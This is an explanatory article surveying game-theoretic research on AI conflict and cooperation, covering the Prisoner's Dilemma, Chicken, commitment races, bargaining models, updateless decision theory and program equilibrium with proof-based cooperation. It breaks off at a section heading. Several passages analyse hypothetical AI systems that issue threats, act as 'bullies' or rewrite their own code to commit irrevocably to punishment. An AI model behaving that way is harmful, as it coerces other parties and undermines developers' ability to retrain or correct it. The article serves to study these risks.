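# Game theory of AI conflict and cooperation without training models

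## What this research is and the game theory it uses

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. Since at least 2013, a small number of researchers have applied it to advanced artificial intelligence. They ask when AI systems would fight, threaten one another or cooperate, how they would deal with people, and whether AI companies would race or hold back. Much of this work consists of definitions and proofs. The researchers describe a situation precisely enough to calculate what each party would do, and they train no models.

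In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) called the concern behind this work "cooperation failures", meaning destructive conflict, coercion, and standoffs that destroy value for long periods. He argued that the losses from a failed bargain may grow with the power of the parties, and that machines may differ from human negotiators in how well they can make credible promises, rewrite themselves, and model one another.

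A game-theoretic model specifies the players, the actions open to each, the payoff each receives for every combination of actions, and the information each has when it acts. Researchers then deduce how the players will behave. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the players are two AI firms. Each chooses a development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, until a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of a slowly advancing safety threshold. Each firm can observe the other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh derive that low risk leads the firms to race, high risk makes mutual restraint stable, and at intermediate risk either pattern can sustain itself. When they change only the information,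 so that a firm learns of its rival's progress after a delay, restraint becomes harder to sustain.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of these models treat each player as an expected-utility maximiser. Such a player assigns a number to every outcome. For each action, it multiplies each outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adds the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Offered a certain 3 or a coin toss between 5 and 0, it takes the 3, because the toss averages only 2.5. The numbers can measure anything the player cares about, including other people's welfare, so the player need not be selfish. Its preferences must be consistent, however, and Clifton warned that those of some AI systems may not be. A system with a human in the loop, or one produced by an evolution-like training process, may follow a mix of rules of thumb that no utility function captures well.

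The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of how individually sensible choices can lead to a bad joint result. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

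A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If Column cooperates, Row's best response is to defect, which gives it 5 instead of 3. If Column defects, Row should still defect, to get 1 instead of 0. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The same holds for Column, so both defect and get 1. That pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

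It is also inefficient, because both players would prefer the outcome where they both cooperate and get 3 each. Moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3 would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, but neither player can make this change alone. Political scientists have long modelled arms races this way, with two states that both arm although both would prefer that neither did.

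AI systems can fall into such traps even when their goals closely match those of people. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) show this in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* with a game adapted from the Traveler's Dilemma. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. People care only about the lower of the two levels, which determines the quality of the service. Each agent's payoff is that lower level plus a bonus of 4 for whichever agent picked it, or 2 each if they tie. If both pick 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, its partner then does better by dropping to 5, and so on until both pick 0 and get 2 each, which is the only equilibrium. A bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 7, but a longer scale can bring the agents' goals arbitrarily close to the human one, and both agents still end up at 0.

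The standard way to get cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to repeat the game. Suppose each player values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, with γ below 1, and both follow the rule "cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever". Keeping to the rule earns 3 every round, which is worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. Breaking it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). With these payoffs, cooperation holds whenever γ is at least one half. Conitzer and Oesterheld think repetition is too weak to rely on. Some games, such as their example of nuclear war, happen only once. Where repetition does work, it typically supports a great many equilibria, good and bad, and the players have no way to know which one to expect.

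### Chicken

The second difficulty, that there are several equilibria and no agreed way to pick one, already appears in the one-shot game Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The payoffs here are Clifton's.

| | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Row drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In Chicken, a driver does best to drive on if the other will swerve and to swerve if the other will drive on, so neither action dominates. The game has two Nash equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives on, and each driver prefers the one where the other swerves. If both act on that preference, they crash.

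The game also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are plans to choose at random with set probabilities. If Column drives on with probability q, Row expects −q from swerving and (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q, from driving on. The two are equal when q is 1/10, and Row then has no reason to favour either action, so it may as well randomise too. When both drivers drive on one time in ten, neither can gain by switching. They crash in one meeting out of a hundred, and each expects a payoff of −0.1. A shared coin toss to decide who yields would give each an expected 0 and no crashes, but both drivers would have to trust the coin and the loser would have to keep to the result.

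The two games give players different incentives. Clifton measures the temptation to exploit a cooperator, which he calls greed, and the loss from being the only one to cooperate, which he calls fear. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, greed is 5 − 3 = 2 and fear is 1 − 0 = 1, so both favour defection. In Chicken, greed is 1 but fear is −9, because a driver who faces someone determined to drive on is far better off giving way. This is why Chicken is the usual model for threats and brinkmanship. A driver who could visibly throw out the steering wheel would win. Both drivers therefore have a reason to bind themselves early, so the game also helps explain commitment races.

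Throwing out the wheel works because it is irreversible. A mere announcement is weaker, and game theorists test it by checking whether it fits a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies remain an equilibrium at every later point the game could reach. A blackmailer's threat fails this test if the blackmailer would lose by carrying it out after the victim refuses, because the victim can foresee that the blackmailer will back down. The theory predicts that such threats are never carried out, but people do not always behave that way. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People typically refuse unfair offers, even though they then get nothing. Clifton points out that AI systems with human-like habits of play might do the same.

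### Why on paper, and by whom

Researchers adopted this method largely because the systems they wanted to study did not exist. Clifton wrote in 2020 that the timing and nature of transformative AI were highly uncertain, and he framed his questions abstractly so that the answers would cover many kinds of system. Theory also takes only a few people's time and hardly any computing power, and AI can now do some of the work. Under Gan's direction, Anthropic's Claude helped to derive and check the algebra for the race model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). Researchers who fear that AI is advancing too fast can also prove theorems without making any model more capable.

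The first of these reasons is now somewhat weaker, because *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier language models play an idealised development race, which puts at least some current systems in the position of the players. Clifton himself saw a danger in relying on theory alone. He wrote that naive use of idealised models of rationality might do more harm than good, as critics have said of some of the formal strategy of the Cold War.

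The research has come from a few groups, several of which have since closed or changed course. The Future of Humanity Institute, founded at Oxford in 2005, produced *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a model of competing AI developers that economists still cite. It shut in April 2024 after the university's philosophy faculty let its staff contracts lapse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California made the mathematics of idealised agents its main focus from 2013, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote early work on programs that cooperate by proof. MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would probably now rank above research. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on the worst outcomes advanced AI might bring, has moved part of its effort to experiments on language models, though its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes continuing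 conceptual work on bargaining. Vincent Conitzer directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, which the Cooperative AI Foundation helped to set up with a $500,000 grant. He and Caspar Oesterheld have written much of the theory of agents that can read or copy one another. Academic economists came to the subject from the study of patent races, which dates from the late 1970s. Drew Fudenberg, who published on those races in 1983, is now working on AI firms.

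### When a valid theorem does not apply

A theorem about rational players carries over to an AI system only if the system satisfies the theorem's assumptions. That depends on how the system is built (its agent architecture), including whether others can read its decision rule, whether its goals are fixed, and whether it can commit itself to a later action. Classical game theory could mostly leave these properties implicit because human players differ little in them, but software agents can differ a great deal.

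The dominance argument for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be tested on a case that Conitzer and Oesterheld study, in which an AI system plays against a copy or near-copy of itself. People would find this situation odd, but it is ordinary for a program that many customers use. In the simplest version, the same deterministic program plays both sides and receives the same input, so it makes the same choice on both. The two cells of the table that contain a 5 and a 0 can therefore never occur, and the program gets 3 on each side if it cooperates and 1 on each side if it defects.

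The proof that defection dominates is still correct, but it compares Row's two actions while holding Column's action fixed, and whoever writes the program cannot vary one action without the other. Philosophers have disagreed about what an agent inside the game should do since Robert Nozick set out the conflict between two decision theories in 1969. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, so it still recommends defection, because one copy's choice does not cause the other's. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperation because it treats an agent's own choice as evidence about what its copy will do.

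Even in a game with four cells, the existence of copies is not enough to predict the outcome, which also depends on who chooses the program, what the program can observe and how it learned. If two customers each choose which program to send, and the programs cannot inspect one another, the customers face the original dilemma and each gains by sending a program that defects. A learning system also may not follow the decision theory its designer prefers, whether causal or evidential. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite results in which one common type of reinforcement learner, a program that learns from reward, behaves more as causal decision theory recommends, while other learning methods lead to evidential behaviour.

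The same difficulty applies to the more elaborate results on commitment, programs that read each other, bargaining, and races between developers, where the players may be firms and the people who run them. Each result assumes something about how its players decide. The question is which assumptions the conclusion needs, and which ones nobody can check without examining a real system.

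## Commitment races: when each side gains by binding itself first

If both drivers in Chicken throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that advanced AI systems could end up in the same position whenever their interests conflict. Each would gain by making a commitment (a binding choice about how to act later) before the other did, so each would be under pressure to commit early, before thinking carefully about what to commit to. Kokotajlo called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and noted that people had been thinking about the problem since 2009. By September 2020 he had added that he considered it one of the most important things to think about.

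Kokotajlo's argument concerns "consequentialists", agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent does not care how its present options came about, for instance whether somebody created them through malice. It will give in to a credible threat if giving in is less bad than the threatened harm, unless it expects that yielding now will invite more threats later. It will also make threats when it expects the victim to yield and not retaliate. Kokotajlo calls consequentialists "cowards" for the first tendency and "bullies" for the second. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate terms, because the other will adapt to that commitment. A potential victim can gain this advantage instead by committing, before anyone threatens it, never to give in, so it also has a reason to hurry.

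Reputation usually limits what one side can gain by committing to a threat first. Even a child who cares only about consequences will not hand over lunch money if doing so would bring the bully back every day. Kokotajlo worries about cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation too weak, for this to matter. Repeated interaction doesn't guarantee a fair outcome either, because the folk theorem shows that it can support many equilibria, including very lopsided ones.

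In a commitment race, which agent moves "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. Suppose system A settles its policy in January, having correctly predicted that system B, which nobody has built yet, will refuse anything less than 80% of some resource. A therefore accepts 20%. B starts running in June and commits to its demand without having studied A at all. B wins the race despite committing later, because A adapted its policy to B's commitment while B chose without responding to A.

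This makes it risky to think about an opponent, since an agent may discover its opponent's commitment and then give in to it. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo thinks the pressure is greatest in acausal bargaining, where agents that may never communicate reach a kind of agreement by reasoning about one another. Others may then be modelling an agent's thoughts while it is still deciding, so it cannot bluff, and it stays open to influence for as long as it keeps thinking.

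Disaster follows if both agents commit without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are formal standards for a fair division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later the two systems meet, and their commitments lock them into war.

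Two reasonable standards for dividing a resource can clash. Suppose A and B must divide 100 units, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. A can use all 100 units, but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50, which maximises the product of their shares. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 66.7 and B about 33.3, two thirds of the most each could use. If A has bound itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their claims add up to 116.7, and each sees the other as a bully. If the standards are swapped, the claims add up to only 83.3, so both can be met. The danger is that each agent will settle on the standard that favours it.

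### A pie of 100

A smaller model shows how the risk of conflict depends on what the agents demand. Two players divide a pie of 100. Each either locks in a demand, which it can never withdraw, or waits. Two players who wait split the pie equally. If only one locks in, it gets its demand and the other takes the rest. If both lock in, their demands are incompatible and both get nothing. For a demand of 80 the payoffs are:

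| | Column waits | Column locks in |
|---|---|---|
| Row waits | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| Row locks in | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

This is a version of Chicken. Two identical players have no way to decide which of them should lock in, which leaves the symmetric mixed equilibrium. D is the demand, which must be more than 50, and p is the probability that the other player locks in.

Locking in pays (1 − p) × D.

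Waiting pays (1 − p) × 50 + p × (100 − D).

Setting the two equal, as before, gives (1 − p)(D − 50) = p(100 − D). This simplifies to D − 50 = 50p, so p = (D − 50)/50. Conflict happens when both sides lock in, which has probability p².

| Demand | Chance that each locks in | Chance of conflict | Expected payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2 | 4% | 48 |
| 80 | 0.6 | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 0.8 | 64% | 18 |

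The more a player would gain from a successful lock-in, the more often both players try it, and the less each can expect to get. With a demand of 80, each averages 18 less than if neither could lock in.

The conflict depends on timing. If Column could see Row's choice before making its own, Row would lock in, Column would wait, and they would split the pie 80 to 20, which is unequal but wastes nothing. The waste comes from cases where both lock in before either learns that the other has.

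A demand of exactly 50 is fair and compatible with the same demand from the other side, and two players who each lock it in are in equilibrium. But against an opponent who has already locked in 80, a player locked in at 50 gets nothing, while one who waited would get 20. Against every other opponent in this model, locking in 50 and waiting yield the same amount. A fair commitment therefore helps only if the other player learns of it in time to be deterred, so even a player who wants no more than half has a reason to hurry.

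### What economists had already proved

Schelling (1980) argued that a bargainer can gain by limiting its own freedom in "An Essay on Bargaining", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* that first appeared in 1956. If a bargainer cannot retreat and its opponent knows this, the opponent must choose between conceding and getting nothing. Schelling also noted that if both sides try this at the same time, and neither can be sure the attempt will work, they may get stuck in incompatible positions.

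Crawford turned this into a formal model in 1982. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes that model and reproduces its main results in a slightly simpler one. Two players announce demands simultaneously. If the demands add up to no more than the whole pie, each player gets what it asked for plus half of anything left over. Otherwise, each player must either stick to its demand or accept the other's offer, and a player who accepts incurs a cost for backing down. Neither player knows these costs when making its demand, and each later learns only its own. The cost is either zero or more than the whole pie is worth, and a player with the higher cost will never back down.

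Both players are tempted to demand too much, because each hopes to be stuck with its demand while its opponent is free to concede. Dutta shows that if each player has a chance q of being stuck, there is always an equilibrium in which they fail to agree with probability q², or 9% of the time when q is 0.3. When the ability to commit is weak, with q below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

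*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) models two bargainers who can each attempt a binding commitment at a small cost. If attempts never fail, three outcomes remain after repeatedly eliminating strategies that are worse whatever the opponent does. In two of them one player takes everything, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict. If attempts succeed only with some probability q below 1, the only remaining outcome is that both players attempt to commit and end in conflict with probability q².

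A simplified version with a pie of 100 shows why making commitments less reliable removes the peaceful outcomes. Each player either stays flexible or tries to commit to taking everything, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If only one attempt succeeds, that player gets 100. If none succeeds, they split the pie, and if both succeed, they get nothing. Against an opponent who is trying to commit, a flexible player gets 50 if the attempt fails, for an average of 50(1 − q). A player who also tries gets 100 if only its own attempt succeeds and 50 if both fail, for an average of 100q(1 − q) + 50(1 − q)², or 50(1 − q²). Trying is therefore better by 50q(1 − q), minus the cost of the attempt. When q is 1, this gain is zero, so the player should stay flexible and avoid the cost. When q is 0.9, the gain is 4.5 if the opponent tries and 45 if the opponent stays flexible, so both players should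 try if an attempt costs less than 4.5.

Therefore, as long as an attempt to commit lowers a player's payoff by less than 4.5, each player should make one, regardless of what the other does. This turns Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players try to commit, and they end in conflict 81% of the time. Each has an expected payoff of 9.5, before subtracting the reduction from the attempt, when it could have had 50.

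Dutta found that this depends heavily on where the power to commit comes from. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a commitment succeeds with a fixed probability, whatever the player demands. Dutta instead drew the cost of backing down from a range between zero and more than the pie is worth, and let both players observe the costs, with slight error, before deciding whether to concede. An extreme demand then hurts the player who makes it, because it leaves the opponent so little that conceding is hardly worth the cost, and the opponent is more likely to hold firm. Disagreement disappears if both players face the same uncertain cost. It also disappears if their costs are independent and high costs are at least as likely as they would be under a uniform distribution from zero to the value of the whole pie.

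In a later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta again let the power to commit depend on the demands, this time in a longer negotiation. Bargainers agree immediately if they would abandon any plan that both wanted to replace. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies groups whose members can declare that they will vote down any offer below some threshold. When agreement has to be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium that wastes part of the surplus. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, which makes sense because the others can leave out a stubborn member.

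These theorems support part of Kokotajlo's argument by showing that rational bargainers can knowingly take a serious risk of disaster, and that under some rules they have no better option. But the players in these models understand the game completely from the start and choose at fixed moments, so the models include no race to stop thinking. Kokotajlo's further claim that agents would commit before they understood their situation rests on informal argument.

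### Would capable agents avoid the trap?

Kokotajlo argues that even a capable AI system may not foresee the disaster in time to choose a better commitment. He expects such agents to weigh the benefits of thinking longer, but he thinks the pressure to influence others will still make them commit sooner than is best for everyone, when they may not yet be very wise. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes a shared pot grow, or ending the game and taking the larger share. Both do well if they keep passing, but each would like to stop just before the other does. General intelligence also helps less here than with most problems, because the opponent may be getting smarter too. Similarly, getting better at chess helps a player beat a fixed opponent more often, but not a copy of itself.

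Kokotajlo also disputes the objection that machines are unlikely to carry out ruinous threats because people seldom do. People can rarely commit themselves to lifelong revenge at will, but a program might do so by changing its own code, and others might be able to verify the change. Some AI systems might be hard to retaliate against, and they might care less about reputation if a single threat could be devastating or if they did not expect to meet many other powerful agents. And people do carry out brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where no authority can stop them. Kokotajlo wants AI systems to be less prone to this than people are.

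He is less sure how to answer a third objection, that any system foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many similar arguments and be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but would not count on it. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the reasoning in a commitment race is not obviously foolish. In the pie example, locking in 80 is the best choice for a player who thinks the other will probably wait.

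A more ambitious objection is that there is no hurry to commit. An agent loses its freedom to commit only when it learns what the other has committed to, and it can delay that by not studying or simulating the other. A superintelligence could therefore think about fairness for as long as it liked, choose a sensible demand, and only then look at its opponent. If both sides did this, their demands would probably be close together, and they could add a rule that keeps the losses from small mismatches low.

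Under one such rule, a player who demands 51 of 100 lets the other keep at most 49, and also destroys half a unit of the other's share for every unit by which its own share falls short of 51. If both demand 51, each ends up with 47, because 49 − ½(51 − 47) = 47. The extra penalty is meant to discourage gambling. Without it, a player could demand 70, win 70 from a timid opponent, and still keep 49 against one who demands 51. Incompatible demands can still destroy much of the total. Compared with an even split, each player loses three units for every unit by which both demands exceed 50, so two demands of 60 leave each player with 20, and two demands of 80 leave both with nothing. Safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain so that all of them do at least as well as before, also aim to limit the damage from incompatible demands.

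The claim that there is no hurry has a weak point, because to choose a sensible demand, an agent has to think about what others are likely to consider sensible, which is already a rough way of predicting their commitments. It may not be able to think about bargaining in general without learning something that weakens its position. Any firm policy is also undermined if many agents make an exception for opponents who committed before they could have known that the agent would yield, since committing early and blindly then becomes advantageous again. The exception is tempting because those opponents were not responding to the agent's policy, so yielding to them seems to encourage nobody.

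### Updateless decision theory

Some decision theorists hope to remove the problem by changing how agents make decisions. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its particular situation. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, a game in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent only loses money by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 1,000 − ½ × 100 = $450, so an updateless agent pays.

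Such an agent can also refuse threats when refusing leaves it worse off, because a policy of refusing would have looked best at the outset. Anyone who can predict this has nothing to gain by threatening it. The agent always acts as if it had already bound itself, so it does not need a separate act of commitment, such as throwing out the steering wheel in a game of Chicken.

But its opponent can do the same. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and he expects agents to have strong incentives to do it as early as possible. What an updateless agent commits to depends on its prior, the beliefs it started with. In the pie example with a demand of 80, suppose two updateless agents each start out believing there is a 30% chance that the other will lock in. Locking in then seems to be worth 0.7 × 80 = 56, and waiting only 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41. Both lock in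 and get nothing, because each chose the best policy under a prior that was wrong.

Defenders of updatelessness correctly point out that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, as long as it responds to each discovery in the way its earlier self would have wanted. But the earlier self still has to decide whether the agent should back down on discovering that its opponent has already committed. An agent that will back down can be exploited by an opponent who knows this, and one that won't will end up in conflict with any opponent that has the same policy. The agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then choosing which facts to act on, because that choice would depend on the facts, including the opponent's commitment. No policy is best for every set of starting beliefs, and different agents may start with different ones.

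A policy between always yielding and never yielding does better. An agent facing a locked-in demand of 80 could refuse just often enough to make the demand unprofitable. If it refuses with probability r, the other player gets 80(1 − r) on average, which is less than the fair 50 whenever r is above 0.375. An opponent who can predict this does better to ask for half. A population can provide the same protection. If more than three in eight of its members insist on an equal split, locking in a demand of 80 against a random opponent earns less than 50 on average.

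This defence depends on the other side predicting it and on both sides agreeing about what is fair. An opponent that committed without predicting the defence will not be deterred, and the refusals then destroy the pie more than a third of the time. Two agents with different standards of fairness would each punish what the other considers a reasonable request, as in Kokotajlo's example. Updatelessness lets an agent keep to a good policy, but it does not make two agents choose compatible policies.

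### What the agents must be like

The argument assumes that agents can bind themselves easily and permanently. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless only because she could not carry it out. Software might be able to carry out such a threat, but an AI system whose developer can retrain it or shut it down cannot easily make its commitments permanent.

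Commitments that can lapse cause less damage. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments lapse at random times and players can then make new ones. Players still begin with incompatible demands, but the resulting delay ends once one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the final terms. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* models players who will probably turn out to be free to compromise. As their power to commit shrinks towards zero, every equilibrium approaches a generalised form of the Nash bargaining solution.

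Conflict also requires commitments that others can verify eventually, but not before they have made their own. An agent gains nothing by binding itself unless others can find out and believe it while they are still free to give way. But if others always found out immediately, they would not bind themselves against an agent that had already done so.

Finally, the agents must not care how a threat came about. People do seem to care. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants divided €12. One proposed a split and the other accepted or rejected it. If they disagreed, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum share. A purely self-interested responder should have demanded €10, since the proposer would do no better by refusing, but responders asked for roughly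 half. In another version, both could commit at the same time, without seeing the other's choice, and neither could withdraw. A commitment race should cause losses in this setting, but both sides mostly committed to an equal split, and in the later rounds they lost almost none of the money. Participants who played without commitments kept losing money to rejected offers.

Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this behaviour. Kokotajlo defines consequentialists as agents without such concerns about how an outcome arose, so the experiment does not refute his argument about them. It does show that the power to make irrevocable commitments is not enough to cause conflict. The participants also had an easier problem than the two AI systems in his example, because both sides could easily see that half of the €12 was a fair share.

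## Programs that cooperate because they can prove the other will

Lock-ins destroy value in a commitment race because each side commits before it knows what the other has done. A commitment that depends on the other side's, such as "I will hold back if you will", could avoid this loss, but two people who each make that promise may end up waiting for each other. Computer programs can avoid this deadlock because one program can read another's code before it acts.

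A program game begins with a base game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the text of the other and outputs an action, and the players receive whatever those actions earn in the base game. Let run(p, q) be the action that program p outputs after reading program q. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, player 1's payoff is

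U₁(p, q) = u₁(run(p, q), run(q, p)),

where u₁ is player 1's payoff in the base game. Player 2's payoff U₂ works the same way. Every program must eventually stop and output an action, whatever it reads. A pair (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium if U₁(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₁(p, q\*) for every program p that player 1 could submit, and the same holds for player 2. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

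Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in the program game. If one player's program defects regardless of what it reads, the other player can do no better than to submit a program that also defects. The program game matters because it has equilibria that the base game lacks.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. Tennenholtz's program compares its own text with the other player's, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise.

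With the payoffs used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who submit this program get 3 each. If one of them switches to any other program, the texts differ, so the opponent defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and both players cooperate in a game they play once.

The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld dated the first proposal to about 1984, named McAfee as one of those who wrote about it in that decade, and said that others had since reinvented it about three times. Howard published a version in 1988. According to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011), his result was that a program can recognise itself. Howard's BASIC program prints "Same Program" when it receives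 its own text and "Different Program" otherwise.

Tennenholtz also proved a general theorem that uses each player's threat point, the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, because a player facing a defector can defect too. A program equilibrium can produce a set of payoffs, one for each player, exactly when the players could produce it by choosing actions, at random if they like, and it gives each player at least its threat point. This is a folk theorem like the one for repeated games, but it needs no repetition, because the programs detect a deviation by comparing texts before anyone acts.

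The proof uses a longer version of the exact-copy program. Its text lists an agreed strategy for each player and a punishment for each player who deviates. If all the texts match, each copy plays its own player's strategy. If one player's text differs, the others hold that player to its threat point.

The agreed strategies need not be fair. Suppose that under the shared text, Row cooperates and Column tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate or defect. Row's expected payoff is then (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 and Column's is (3 + 5)/2 = 4. This is also an equilibrium, because Row would get at most 1 by submitting a different program.

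The same method works on the pie of 100 from the discussion of commitment races, where each player could wait or lock in a demand of 80. Both players could submit a program that waits if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise locks in. They would then get 50 each, compared with an average of 32 each in the mixed equilibrium. A player who submitted a different program would face a lock-in and get at most 20. But a pair of programs that gives one player 80 and the other 20 is also an equilibrium, so readable programs can prevent the loss from both players locking in without determining how the pie is split.

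A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can fail to cooperate with a program that does the same thing. If two programmers both write Tennenholtz's program, but one types an extra space that has no effect on how the code runs, the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1 instead of 3. Howard had already noticed this problem. In Oesterheld's example, one programmer writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate" and the other writes the same test the other way round. The players must therefore agree on the exact text beforehand, which is hard if they write complicated programs independently, perhaps years apart.

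Comparing what programs do instead of how they are written would not be an easy fix. Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave identically. Oesterheld's two versions also behave differently, as Filan observed, because each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's. However, a program only needs to know whether its opponent will cooperate, not whether the two are the same.

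### Looking for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that try to prove what their opponents will do. The simplest example, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. These programs have unlimited time to look for proofs, which no real program has. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analysed a version with a limited proof search called DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", which later work calls DupocBot.

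DupocBot(k) reads its opponent's code and looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that the opponent will cooperate with DupocBot(k). If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. The proofs are written in a fixed formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A system about numbers can handle statements about programs because every program and proof can be encoded as a number.

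DupocBot's move is easy to predict against a program that ignores its input. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because it cannot prove the false statement that DefectBot will cooperate. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, once k is large enough to allow the short proof that CooperateBot will cooperate.

When k is large, the program cooperates with a copy of itself. This case is much harder to predict, because the first copy cooperates only if it can prove that the second will, which depends on whether the second can prove that the first will, and so on. It seems that a proof would have to follow this chain for ever, so that both searches would run out and both programs would defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two copies would do. After discussing it in groups for around five minutes,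 about 95% predicted defection.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let ⊢ φ mean that a proof system proves the statement φ, and let □φ be the statement, written inside the system, that φ has a proof. Löb's theorem is:

If ⊢ (□φ → φ), then ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove "if φ has a proof, φ is true", then it can prove φ itself. Even a reliable system therefore can't prove this conditional for every statement φ, which is surprising because the conditional looks harmless. If φ is a contradiction, the conditional amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves the contradiction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

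For two copies of DupocBot, let φ be the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". The program cooperates whenever its search finds a proof of φ of at most k symbols, so the proof system can prove from the code that if such a proof exists, φ is true. Löb's theorem needs the same condition, but without the limit on length. Ignoring that limit for now, the argument for cooperation runs as follows.

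1. Construct a statement Ψ that means "if Ψ has a proof, the two programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for building statements that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Together with Ψ, this yields a proof that the programs cooperate.
3. A proof that the programs cooperate makes them cooperate, because of how their code works. So if Ψ has a proof, the programs cooperate.
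4. The conclusion just reached is Ψ itself, which therefore now has a proof. It follows that the programs cooperate.

This argument relies on one fact about the code and one statement that refers to itself, without following the chain of one copy proving what the other proves. The same argument would not work for proving that the copies defect, because DupocBot's code does nothing in response to a proof of defection.

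*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that such a proof can fit within k symbols. The proof must mention the number k, but writing a number takes only as many symbols as it has digits, so the proof grows much more slowly than k and fits once k is large enough. If k is too small for any proof to fit, both copies defect.

### Why nobody can exploit DupocBot

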